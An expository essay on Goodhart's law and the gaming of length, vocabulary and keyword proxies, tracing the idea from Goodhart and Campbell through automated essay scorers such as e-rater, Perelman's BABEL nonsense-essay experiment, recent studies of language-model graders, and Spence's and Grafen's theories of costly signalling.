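# How Length, Vocabulary, Keywords and Volume Are Gamed When They Are Used to Judge Quality

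## Proxies and Goodhart's law

Teachers, employers, journal editors and search engines all have to judge more material than anyone can read closely. Most of them come to rely on features that are quick to check, such as how long a text is, how many uncommon words it contains, whether it mentions the right terms, and how many items its author has produced. Each of these features is a proxy, something easy to measure that an evaluator uses in place of the quality that matters. A filter is a rule that accepts, rejects or ranks candidates by one or more proxies. For example, "Reject every essay under 500 words" is a filter whose only proxy is length.

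Candidates who learn that longer essays score higher will write longer essays. A student might do so by reading two more books, which improves the essay as well as lengthening it, or by making every point twice, which only lengthens it. The second approach is gaming, which means raising a proxy without raising the quality it stands for. The resulting problem is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it to control behaviour.

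### Why proxies worked

One reason to use proxies is to save time. Reading 600 applications carefully, at twenty minutes each, takes 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person, while a computer can sort them by length at once. Charles Goodhart, the economist after whom the law is named, wrote in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), that shortage of time and the cost of information make it rational to use less information than one could obtain. He was discussing how people form expectations, but the point also applies to judging applications. Sometimes more time would not help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that the true goal may be too hard to compute or describe, or may be unknown. Being a good scientist, for example, is hard to quantify, so institutions substitute the impact of the scientist's work, and then substitute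 a count of citations for the impact.

Length, rare words, keywords and counts were useful signs of quality for a long time, because effort and knowledge produced both. A student who knows a subject has more to say about it. Wide reading supplies uncommon words along with better ideas. An engineer who has worked with a particular database will name it on an application without trying to match the advertisement, and a scientist who works hard and well will usually finish more papers than one who does neither. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this structure a shared cause in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their diagram, arrows would run from effort and knowledge to both length and quality, with no arrow between length and quality.

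Adding words does not improve an essay, even when length predicts its grade well. Nor can an evaluator use length to judge between writers who are equal in effort and knowledge, since any differences in length among them come from something else, such as a wordy style. Ellis Page's 1966 essay-scoring program used real correlations, but they came from students who had no reason to write for a word counter.

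### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's own case concerned the quantity of money. When Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, economists were arguing over whether the public's demand for money was predictable. If it was, a central bank could control the quantity of money by changing interest rates, without rationing bank lending directly. Goodhart estimated the relationship between interest rates and the demand for money for the Bank in 1970 and found it quite stable. The Bank used this result as one argument for ending lending controls that had been in force almost continuously since 1939. A 1971 reform, Competition and Credit Control, ended them.

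In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and the broad measure of money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart recalled that the equation "broke down within a couple of years of being estimated". Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest on them. Banks competed so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed, which would raise the total without a matching rise in spending. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain the narrow measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen, stayed predictable.

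That observation became a line in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the paper in 1976, says the paper contains the first reference to what became known as Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody leans on it to control events. He meant it as a joke. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he said it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis, unlike the economist Robert Lucas's critique of the same period. Lucas argued that a change of policy changes how people behave, so relationships estimated under the old policy are a poor guide to the new one. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the figures were collected.

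The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. He wrote, as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, that heavier reliance on a social statistic in making decisions exposes it to greater "corruption pressures" and makes it likelier to "distort and corrupt" whatever it was supposed to track. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid its contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the test.

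Campbell probably came first. *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions* recounts that Jeffery Rodamar, who investigated the question in 2018, found Campbell's formulations in talks from May and October 1974, about nine months or more before Goodhart presented his in Sydney. Neither seems to have taken the idea from the other, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) treats them as independent discoveries.

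Most people now quote the law in a shorter form, which says that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. That sentence comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, was writing about the "audit explosion" in British universities, and her example was examinations. The more everyone expects a good degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability a year before Strathern, with the reformulation, and Strathern only with popularizing it.

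These versions make different claims about what happens when an evaluator grades by length. Goodhart's implies that the correlation between length and quality will tend to fall. This can happen without dishonesty, as it did when banks competed for deposits in the way the reform invited. Campbell added that using the indicator distorts the activity it measures. In this case, students will learn to write badly and at length, and their teachers may start to teach them how. Campbell also held that the pressure increases as a decision depends more on the indicator. Strathern's version covers any measure and leaves out both the statistics and the differences in degree. It is the easiest to remember but probably the least accurate, since a proxy can lose only part of its value.

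### Four ways for length to stop tracking quality

None of these wordings explains why the regularity fails, but Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In their basic setting, an evaluator (they say "regulator") cannot observe the goal and so accepts every candidate whose proxy reaches a threshold.

Regressional Goodhart occurs even when nobody is gaming the measure. If an evaluator picks the longest essays from a large pile, they will tend to be high both in quality and in other things that add length, such as a wordy style. Their quality will therefore tend to be less exceptional than their length. If length and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, an essay three standard deviations longer than average should be about 2.1 standard deviations better than average, so it is still likely to be good. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most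 fundamental of the four because it occurs with every inexact proxy.

Extremal Goodhart concerns essays outside the range in which anybody checked the rule. Suppose that essays of 200 to 800 words average one point of quality for every 200 words. For a 4,000-word essay, the same line predicts 20 points, on a scale that may stop at ten. The relationship may flatten out beyond 800 words, or very long essays may come mostly from people who paste in old coursework. Either way, the evaluator will misjudge these essays, even if their writers have never heard of the rule.

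In causal Goodhart, the evaluator's own intervention weakens the proxy. A teacher who notices that good essays are long may require 800 words from everyone. The requirement doesn't change students' knowledge or effort, so weak essays grow longer without getting better. Since nearly all essays are now about the same length, length no longer separates good ones from weak ones. An intervention that improves the essays can also weaken the proxy, though most teachers would accept that. If the teacher gives every student the same good reading list and ten hours to work through it, the essays may become both longer and better, but the students will differ less in knowledge and effort, and the remaining differences in length will mostly reflect style.

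In adversarial Goodhart, someone other than the evaluator causes the collapse while pursuing a different goal. A school can do this without changing any essays. If it may enter ten in a competition and knows that the judges screen by length, it can enter its ten longest instead of its ten best. The judges then select on length from essays the school has already selected on length, which makes the regressional problem worse. When the evaluator's own reward supplies the motive, Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story (possibly a legend) about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Researchers at the University of Bonn (2023) describe a better documented case from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid for rat tails as proof of dead rats. Rats without tails were soon running through the city, presumably because the catchers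 had released them to breed.

### Padding

Padding is the cobra effect for essay length, and it combines the adversarial and causal mechanisms. It is adversarial because the writer is the one acting, and the writer wants a grade while the evaluator wants good essays. It is causal because the writer sets the length directly without changing the quality, as the teacher did with the 800-word minimum. Length always had causes other than knowledge and effort, such as a willingness to repeat oneself. An evaluator could ignore that willingness while it stayed roughly constant, which it did as long as nobody had a reason to repeat themselves on purpose, but a reward for length gives every writer such a reason.

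A ranking by length is easy to game. Suppose four essays have quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the writer of the weakest learns that the evaluator ranks by length.

| Essay | Quality | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 900 |
| B | 2 | 400 | 400 |
| C | 3 | 600 | 600 |
| D | 4 | 800 | 800 |

Before the padding, the correlation between length and quality is exactly 1. The calculation multiplies each essay's difference from the average quality by its difference from the average length, then adds the four products. This sum is divided by the square root of the sum of the squared quality differences times the sum of the squared length differences. Both the sum of the products and the divisor are 1,000. After the padding, the average length is 675 words, the products sum to −50 and the divisor is about 859, so the correlation is about −0.06. The weakest essay now ranks first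 by length, so an evaluator who takes only the longest essay gets the worst of the four instead of the best. For one who takes the two longest, the average quality falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the same as the expected average for two essays chosen at random.

Length still correlates perfectly with quality across essays B, C and D. The correlation across all four collapsed because only one writer padded. Had all four added 700 words, the lengths would be 900, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,500, the correlation would be 1 again and the ranking would be right, but the evaluator would have to read 4,800 words instead of 2,000. Strathern's sentence would be false in that case, since length would still be a good measure. Campbell's worry would still be justified, because every essay would be worse to read. So how well length tracks quality depends largely on which writers pad and by how much, and therefore on the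 imitation cost, meaning the effort a weak candidate needs to look like a strong one.

### How hard an evaluator can select

Even when no one pads their writing, an evaluator using a slightly wrong proxy has to decide how strictly to select by it, for example whether to take the top half by length or the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is quality and ξ is an error unrelated to quality. They study how the correlation between M and G within the top fraction α of candidates by M changes as α shrinks. Harder selection becomes useless under what they call a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one. They prove that which law applies depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

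If quality and error both follow normal distributions, very large errors are extremely rare. As the evaluator becomes more selective, the correlation between proxy and quality within the selected group weakens only very slowly, and the expected quality of that group keeps rising. The proxy remains informative roughly as long as α, the fraction of candidates selected, is larger than exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. If the overall correlation between proxy and quality is 0.99, this limit is about one candidate in fifty billion.

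When errors follow a power law, most are small but a few are enormous, as when a few writers hand in twenty times the usual length for no good reason. If quality has a ceiling, an enormous score is then almost certainly due to error. As the evaluator becomes more selective, the expected quality of the selected work rises at first, then falls, eventually approaching that of a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counter-productive. At a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is the top 14%. At 0.9, which would be high for essay evaluation, it is roughly the top half. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

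These results assume that the error is independent of quality. Padding violates this assumption because strong writers produce long essays anyway, so weak writers have more to gain from adding words. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and find that doing so matters little with normal distributions. As long as quality varies more than the error does, harder selection still raises expected quality, even as the correlation within the top group fades, a result they call benign. They also construct a case in which the error has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to fall on the lowest-quality candidates. Expected quality then falls towards the bottom of its range as the threshold rises, and an evaluator who accepted only the very highest scores would do worse than one who chose at random. A thinner tail makes this decline faster, so an evaluator who knows how often large errors occur,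 but not which candidates receive them, cannot tell how much selection is safe.

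## Scoring essays by length and rare words, from 1966

### Trins and proxes

In December 1964 Ellis Page and colleagues at the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade, an attempt to write a program that would give school essays the same grades that teachers would. By 1966 Page had a working version and had invented two words to describe it. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is a proxy for that quality that a computer can measure, such as the proportion of words not on a list of common ones.

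Page explained the method in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). At least four teachers had judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxes in each essay, including its number of commas, number of spelling errors, length and average word length. Multiple regression then weighted the 30 figures so that their sum came as close as possible to the teachers' grades.

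The best single predictors measured word choice. Average word length correlated with the grade at 0.51, and the number of common words at −0.48. Essay length correlated at only 0.32, although it received the largest weight in the combined formula. The formula's correlation with the grade was 0.71. Page also used weights from one set of essays to grade 138 essays by other students. He printed the correlations among the grades from the program and four teachers under the title "Which One is the Computer?" The program agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with one another.

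The same 30 proxes predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (0.71) almost as well as their ratings of style (0.73). Page acknowledged that the program "largely ignored order and sequence", so a student could probably have shuffled the words in every sentence and kept most of the grade.

### How e-rater computes a score

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for admission to graduate schools, has scored essays by computer since 1999 with a program called e-rater. ETS researchers Attali and Burstein describe its second version in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006), and gave figures for a slightly earlier build in *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (2004). The program still relied on proxes, but only ten or twelve, with names a teacher would recognize.

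The program measures organization and development from the essay's structure. It labels each sentence as background, thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion, and treats a run of sentences with the same label as one element. An element is usually a paragraph. A standard five-paragraph essay should have eight of the elements that count: a thesis, three main points, support for each, and a conclusion. The organization feature measures how close the essay comes to those eight, and the development feature is the average number of words per element.

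To measure vocabulary, the program computes the average word length and checks how rare the words are in a large sample of English. It also counts errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style per word, and compares the essay's words with those in human-graded essays at each score.

To score an essay, the program expresses each of these features as a number of standard deviations above or below the average essay, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results. It then rescales the total to match the scale human graders use, which runs from 1 to 6. The weights usually come from a regression on human grades, as Page's did, though ETS can also set them by judgement.

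In the 2004 regressions, averaged over ten groups of tests and school grades, the number of elements had 26% of the total weight and their average length had 14%. Word length had 10%, word rarity 8% and grammar 6%. An essay one standard deviation above average in both the number and the length of its elements therefore gains 0.40 before rescaling, compared with 0.06 for an essay equally far above average in grammar.

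The number of elements multiplied by their average length is roughly the number of words in the essay. So length affects the score even in the 2006 version, which has no separate feature for it. Length also affected the vocabulary score in the 2004 version, which measured an essay's vocabulary by its fifth-rarest word, because a long essay is more likely than a short one to contain five rare words.

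Across almost 18,000 essays, word count correlated between 0.71 and 0.83 with the average human grade, depending on the test, and Attali and Burstein called it the most important predictor that a computer could calculate. An unrestricted regression would have given it a large weight. They tried fixing the weight in advance instead, and found that 10% or 20% produced nearly all the available agreement with human graders. On one type of essay for the GMAT, a business school admission test, agreement peaked at 20%. ETS could therefore limit the direct influence of word count with almost no loss of accuracy, although the structural features still measured length indirectly.

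By 2006 Attali and Burstein no longer considered agreement with human graders enough to show that a scoring program was valid. They conceded that a program that only counted words would agree with human graders almost as well as human graders agree with each other, and added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

### Length and the time allowed

Length predicts grades so well partly because of the conditions in which students write test essays. Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and became a persistent critic of automated scoring, compared essays written under different time limits. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012) reports the share of the variance in scores that length accounts for, which is the square of the correlation between length and score.

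| Time to write | Variance in scores that length accounts for | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| No time limit, at most 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

The last row comes from a 1990 study of essays for a first-year psychology course. The other rows combine College Board research reports, a study by Milo Beckman, a student, and Perelman's data from MIT. The students and topics differed as well as the time allowed, so the time limit may not explain the whole decline.

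Still, we would expect a decline if knowledge and fluency produce both length and quality. A student with 25 minutes and an unfamiliar topic writes until the time or the ideas run out, and a fluent writer with plenty to say writes more. With three days, anyone can reach any reasonable length, so the remaining differences in length mostly reflect choice. Most ordinary assignments also specify a length, like the teacher's 800-word minimum, which leaves a grader few differences in length to use.

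Perelman concludes that the strong correlation is an artefact of an unnatural task, since nobody outside a test asks for 25 minutes of prose on a general proposition. This is a good argument against the task but a weaker one against grading it by length, because the time limit that makes the task unnatural also makes length hard to fake. The GRE allowed 30 minutes for each essay, so writing 990 words meant writing 33 words a minute with no pause for thought.

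### The BABEL experiment

Perelman's best-known attack on e-rater removed that difficulty by having a computer do the writing. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL returns a nonsense essay with long, rare words in mostly plausible sentence patterns. The team worked largely from ETS's published list of features. Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they met once a week and finished in four weeks. One essay that received the top score contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

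Perelman submitted BABEL's output to ScoreItNow, a practice site where e-rater scored GRE essays of up to 1,000 words. To get close to that limit, he generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random. The site scored 38 essays, in 19 pairs. Sixteen got a 6, the maximum, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. None scored below 4. The individual results, which Perelman published on the page *BABEL Generator*, fall into three groups by length.

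| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Every essay was nonsense, so differences in quality cannot explain why the longest did best. Another essay, of 1,071 words, received no score because it was over the limit. The automatic comments on the top-scoring essays praised their "clear and insightful position on the issue".

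The practice site used e-rater alone, but on the real GRE at least one trained person also read each essay, according to the ETS description that Perelman quotes. If the human score and e-rater's were close, ETS averaged them. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and ETS used the two human scores. A BABEL essay would almost certainly have failed under this procedure. Perelman was concerned that testing companies meant to drop the human readers as the number of tests grew.

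### The case for e-rater

One of the testers' main arguments for e-rater was its consistency. Attali and Burstein checked whether a student's score on one essay predicted the score on another, using nearly 2,000 students who had each written at least two. The correlation was 0.60 for e-rater, against 0.50 for a single human grader and 0.58 for the average of two. After correction for the noise in both kinds of score, e-rater's scores and the human ones correlated at 0.93, which suggests that the program and the graders were measuring nearly the same thing. However, the correlation for word count alone was 0.56, so a measure that the same researchers considered invalid was nearly as consistent as e-rater.

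ETS also tested how much a student could gain from a memorized vocabulary. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. The swap is realistic because a candidate could plausibly memorize a list of such synonyms, but it changes at most ten words in a 200-word essay. The researchers also left the essays' length and structure alone, and those features had more than twice the weight of vocabulary in the 2004 regressions.

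Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) responded directly to BABEL in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 test questions and ran them through the 2014 version of e-rater. Most scored 4 or 5, and none triggered the warnings that ETS uses to send suspicious essays to a human reader. A 2016 version, with new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores on three of the five writing tasks but did not change the scores on a task that asked candidates to compare two sources.

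Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognize BABEL essays from the features that e-rater already computed. It sorted 41,260 test essays, about half from BABEL and half from real candidates, without error. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from actual tests, and it flagged 76 according to the paper's abstract, or 90 according to the breakdown by task. Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or declared them unscorable, so the detector put almost no honest candidates at risk. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) later obtained a patent on it.

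The classifier worked so well because BABEL essays had such extreme feature values. On the vocabulary feature, their values did not overlap with those of real essays on any of the five tasks. This is extremal Goodhart: ETS had fitted e-rater's weights to ordinary student essays, and the formula kept adding points for rare words far beyond the range in which anyone had checked it. E-rater used only each feature's value, with no check on whether a human candidate would ever produce it, and the classifier in effect added that check.

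### Coached students

Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist. No candidate can run BABEL in an examination room, and its inventors built it as a demonstration. He thought the real threat was students whose teachers or tutors know which features count. These students can learn some long words, pad every paragraph with paired adverbs, and memorize connecting phrases that fit any topic. Their essays would stay within the normal range on every feature, so a detector that looks for abnormal values would have little to flag.

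Students were using such methods before e-rater existed. Perelman cites a 1983 report on placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern at once, but a program that counts transitions would have treated it as good structure.

His strongest evidence is a 2012 study in which ETS's own researchers Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human and e-rater scores on GRE essays by country. On the task that asks for an argument, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because they have students memorize long passages to reproduce in the test. A human reader may notice that such a passage does not quite fit the question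 and mark it down, but e-rater scores it as grammatical, well-organized text.

ETS offered memorization as a possible explanation for the gap but had not shown that it was the cause. Perelman suggests that e-rater may also favour native speakers of Mandarin because it misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the". The same studies found that e-rater scored African American candidates lower than human graders did. ETS continued to study such differences, and *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) lists "shell text", the kind of stock passages that coaching supplies, among its subjects.

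Perelman and ETS have not settled how much a coached student can gain while still writing something that looks normal. The test by Bejar and colleagues suggests that ten fancy words will not raise a score much, but the scores from mainland China suggest that whole memorized passages may raise it a good deal more. Such passages also take more work to prepare, which is presumably why candidates pay schools for them. Perelman adds that this favours wealthier candidates, while poorer ones may believe the official statement that the test mainly rewards critical thinking.

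### Language models as graders

E-rater and BABEL date from when grading programs could not follow the meaning of a sentence. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can follow much of it, and they can grade without first learning from marked essays. A teacher gives the model the scoring guide and the essay and asks for a grade.

Such models' scores correlate less with length than teachers' scores do. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 openly available models grade 1,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length. For the models, the median correlation was 0.42, and none exceeded 0.51. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays about half a point higher than the human graders did, and the longest fifth about 0.8 points lower. In contrast,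 language models that grade other models' answers have often favoured long ones.

We can't tell from this whether teachers give too much credit for length or the models miss things that long essays do better. Rangel and Davalos found that length still had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores after they controlled for the typical model's score, but either would produce that result. The models also avoid extreme grades. Essays that human graders gave a 6 averaged only 4.0 from the models, and since the best essays tend to be long, this partly explains why the models give long essays less credit than teachers do.

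How well models agree with human graders also depends on the kind of essay and the way it is graded. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five openly available models and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On essays from the collection that Rangel and Davalos used, which receive a single overall grade, the best result was 0.60. On two collections of essays by students learning English, where the models graded several traits separately, the best results were 0.41 and 0.32. The models often graded grammar and conventions more harshly than people did.

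The correlation between length and grades across honest essays is weak evidence of what happens when somebody pads one. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested padding directly. They altered 545 short answers about handling situations at work or in college and had a scoring system that relies on language models grade them again. Pasting in a second copy of the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. This is a considerable improvement over an earlier neural scorer, in which the same duplication had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Adding a restatement of the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged. However, adding one stock sentence, which promised to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised the average from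 3.11 to 3.28, a small gain that any candidate could get by memorizing the sentence.

Walsh and Ivan also had a language model rewrite the answers at higher and lower reading levels, with longer or shorter words and sentences, and found that the scores generally changed little. But they had designed their scoring system to ignore writing quality, because the test measures skills such as teamwork. An essay grader has to consider style to some extent. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two openly available models consistently marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing, but marked down mathematics and programming answers much less. A penalty for informality is different from a reward for rare words, but it gives students a similar reason to polish their wording.

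Schools that want model grades to match their teachers' grades may reintroduce length themselves. Rangel and Davalos used the same measure of agreement as Kucia and colleagues, on which testing programmes usually require 0.70. The best openly available model reached 0.60. They then used 100 human-graded essays to convert word count into grades, and word count alone reached 0.69. Word count combined with the average grade from the three best models reached 0.76, slightly above the 0.745 reported for two human graders. A stronger commercial model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.75 without such help, but on only 50 essays, with a margin of error from 0.59 to 0.85.

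The combined formula is cheap and accurate for essays by students who do not know about it. In Rangel and Davalos's worked example, the score rises by 1.39 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the word count. Doubling an essay's length therefore adds about 0.96 points, more than the width of any band for grades 2 to 5. A student in one of those bands who repeated the whole essay would move up at least one grade if the models' own grades stayed the same. If the models marked the padded essay down by half a point, the formula would subtract only about 0.29, leaving a gain of roughly two-thirds of a point.

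## Why a signal that is costly to fake can be trusted: theory from 1973

Anyone can double an essay's length by pasting it in twice, but writing 990 sensible words in half an hour is much easier for a fluent student than for a weak one. Economists and biologists have both built theories of signals on that difference in difficulty. A signal is something a candidate does or shows from which an evaluator infers hidden quality. Both groups ask when the signals candidates choose will reveal which of them are good, even though all of them want to look good.

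### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer that cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants cannot change some of their visible characteristics, such as age, but they can change others, such as education, by spending money, time and effort. The employer pays each applicant what it expects someone with their characteristics to be worth. Some time after hiring them, it learns how productive they actually are and adjusts its expectations for the next round of hiring.

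In Spence's numerical example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5, perhaps because strong workers learn faster. Education does not make anybody more productive. The employer believes that workers with at least y* units of education are strong and the rest are weak, so it offers a wage of 2 to those with at least y* and 1 to the rest.

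Under that offer, nobody has a reason to stop partway to the threshold or go beyond it, so each worker chooses between no education, which leaves them with 1, and exactly y* units. A weak worker who reaches the threshold is left with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A strong worker who reaches it is left with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So at any threshold between 1 and 2, only the strong workers choose to get the education.

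| Threshold | Weak worker's wage minus cost | Strong worker's wage minus cost | Who reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Strong workers only |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

With a threshold of 1.5, the employer finds that its educated workers are worth 2 and the others 1, as it expected. It has no reason to change its offer, and the workers have no reason to change their choices. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which good and bad candidates choose different signals, so that the signal reveals quality. With a threshold of 0.8, the employer would soon notice that it was paying 2 to people worth 1.

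The threshold of 1.5 works because a weak worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by only 1, while a strong worker can get the same raise for 0.75.

### When signalling becomes cheaper

Suppose a new tool makes education ten times cheaper for everyone, so that a unit costs a weak worker 0.1 and a strong worker 0.05. If the employer leaves the threshold at 1.5, weak workers can reach it for 0.15, and all of them will. The employer can separate the two groups again by raising the threshold. Spence shows that if a unit costs weak workers a₁ and strong workers a₂, the threshold must lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂, here between 10 and 20. A threshold of 15 would again cost a weak worker 1.5 and a strong worker 0.75 to reach.

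The signal is then as informative as before, and strong workers spend no more on it, but they have to produce ten times as much of it. If the signal is an essay instead of a qualification, somebody also has to read ten times as many words. Spence's model doesn't include this extra work, because an employer can see a level of education at a glance.

Raising the threshold also works only if people can acquire more education than the old threshold required. In one of Spence's examples, which uses the original costs, people can buy only one unit of education or three. Three units cost a strong worker 1.5, which is more than the raise is worth, and one unit is too little to set strong workers apart, so no threshold works even though the costs still differ. After the tenfold fall in costs, a limit of eight units would cause the same problem, because a weak worker would gain by matching any amount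 that a strong worker could acquire.

If education costs both kinds of worker the same, no threshold can separate them. At a cost of 0.5 per unit, the threshold would have to be above 2 to keep weak workers out and below 2 to bring strong workers in. Making education a hundred times more expensive for both only moves that point from 2 to 0.02. In this model, education provides information only if its cost differs between the two kinds of worker, however high that cost is.

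When the signal costs weak workers only slightly more than strong ones, only a narrow range of thresholds separates the two groups. At costs of 1 and 0.9, the threshold must fall between 1 and about 1.11. If costs also vary among equally able workers, as they will when some people are better at gaming than others, a threshold in that narrow range will admit some weak workers and exclude some strong ones.

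An employer may keep demanding a signal that carries no information. Suppose that half the workers are weak and that a unit of education costs everybody 1. The employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units is weak and pays them 1. It pays everyone else 1.5, the average worth of all workers. Workers who get the 0.4 units are left with 1.1 after paying for them, which is more than 1, so everybody gets them. The employer therefore never meets an applicant without the qualification and never learns that its assumption is wrong. All the workers would be better off if the requirement disappeared, but any one of them who ignored it would be worse off.

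### The peacock's tail

Biologists had a similar problem with the peacock, whose long, bright train attracts peahens but also seems to make him easier to catch. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that the train was useful because of this danger. It was a handicap that tested the male, so a peahen who chose a male with a large train could be confident that he was strong enough to survive with it. Zahavi later extended this into the handicap principle, which holds that all signals must be costly, and even wasteful, to be reliable.

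Many biologists did not believe Zahavi's idea, and Penn and Számadó (2019) recount their early objections in *The Handicap Principle*. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a choosy female's sons would inherit the handicap along with their father's quality, and in several mathematical models the disadvantage outweighed the benefit. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, evolution should favour males with one leg and one eye.

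Opinion changed after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) presented a model in which each male adjusts his display to his own quality. In its worked example, quality is a male's chance of survival at the minimum level of display, and his actual chance is that number raised to a power that increases with display. Going from the first power to the second reduces a strong male's chance from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of one fifth, and a weak male's from 0.2 to 0.04, a loss of four fifths. As with education in Spence's model, the same signal is a greater burden for the weak. Strong males therefore display more than weak ones, and females can work out a male's quality from his display.

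The display can use up nearly all of a strong male's advantage in survival. If females in effect choose the best of about four males, and the weakest male has a 0.2 chance of survival, then under Grafen's formula a male who starts at 0.8 displays so much that his chance falls to about 0.21. He still does far better overall because he gets many more mates. His display has to be so large because each male must exceed the one just below him by enough to make imitation unprofitable, and these margins add up. If the weakest male's chance were 0.05, the same strong male would end at about 0.14, so the best candidates have to display more when the field includes worse ones.

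Grafen concluded that stable signals of quality must be honest, must be costly, and must cost worse males more. He declared Zahavi's main claims vindicated and wrote that "only costs enforce honesty". He also said that a signal equally costly to good and bad males could not work, which is Spence's result. Grafen considered the economists' models fundamentally different from his own, but Penn and Számadó call them nearly identical. Biologists came to widely accept the handicap hypothesis after Grafen's paper, according to Fromhage (2022) in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*.

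### Costly to fake but cheap to send

Grafen's second conclusion, that honest signals must be costly, turned out to be wrong. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose an animal can signal any quality up to its true one for free, but dies if it signals anything higher. Every animal will then signal its true quality at no cost.

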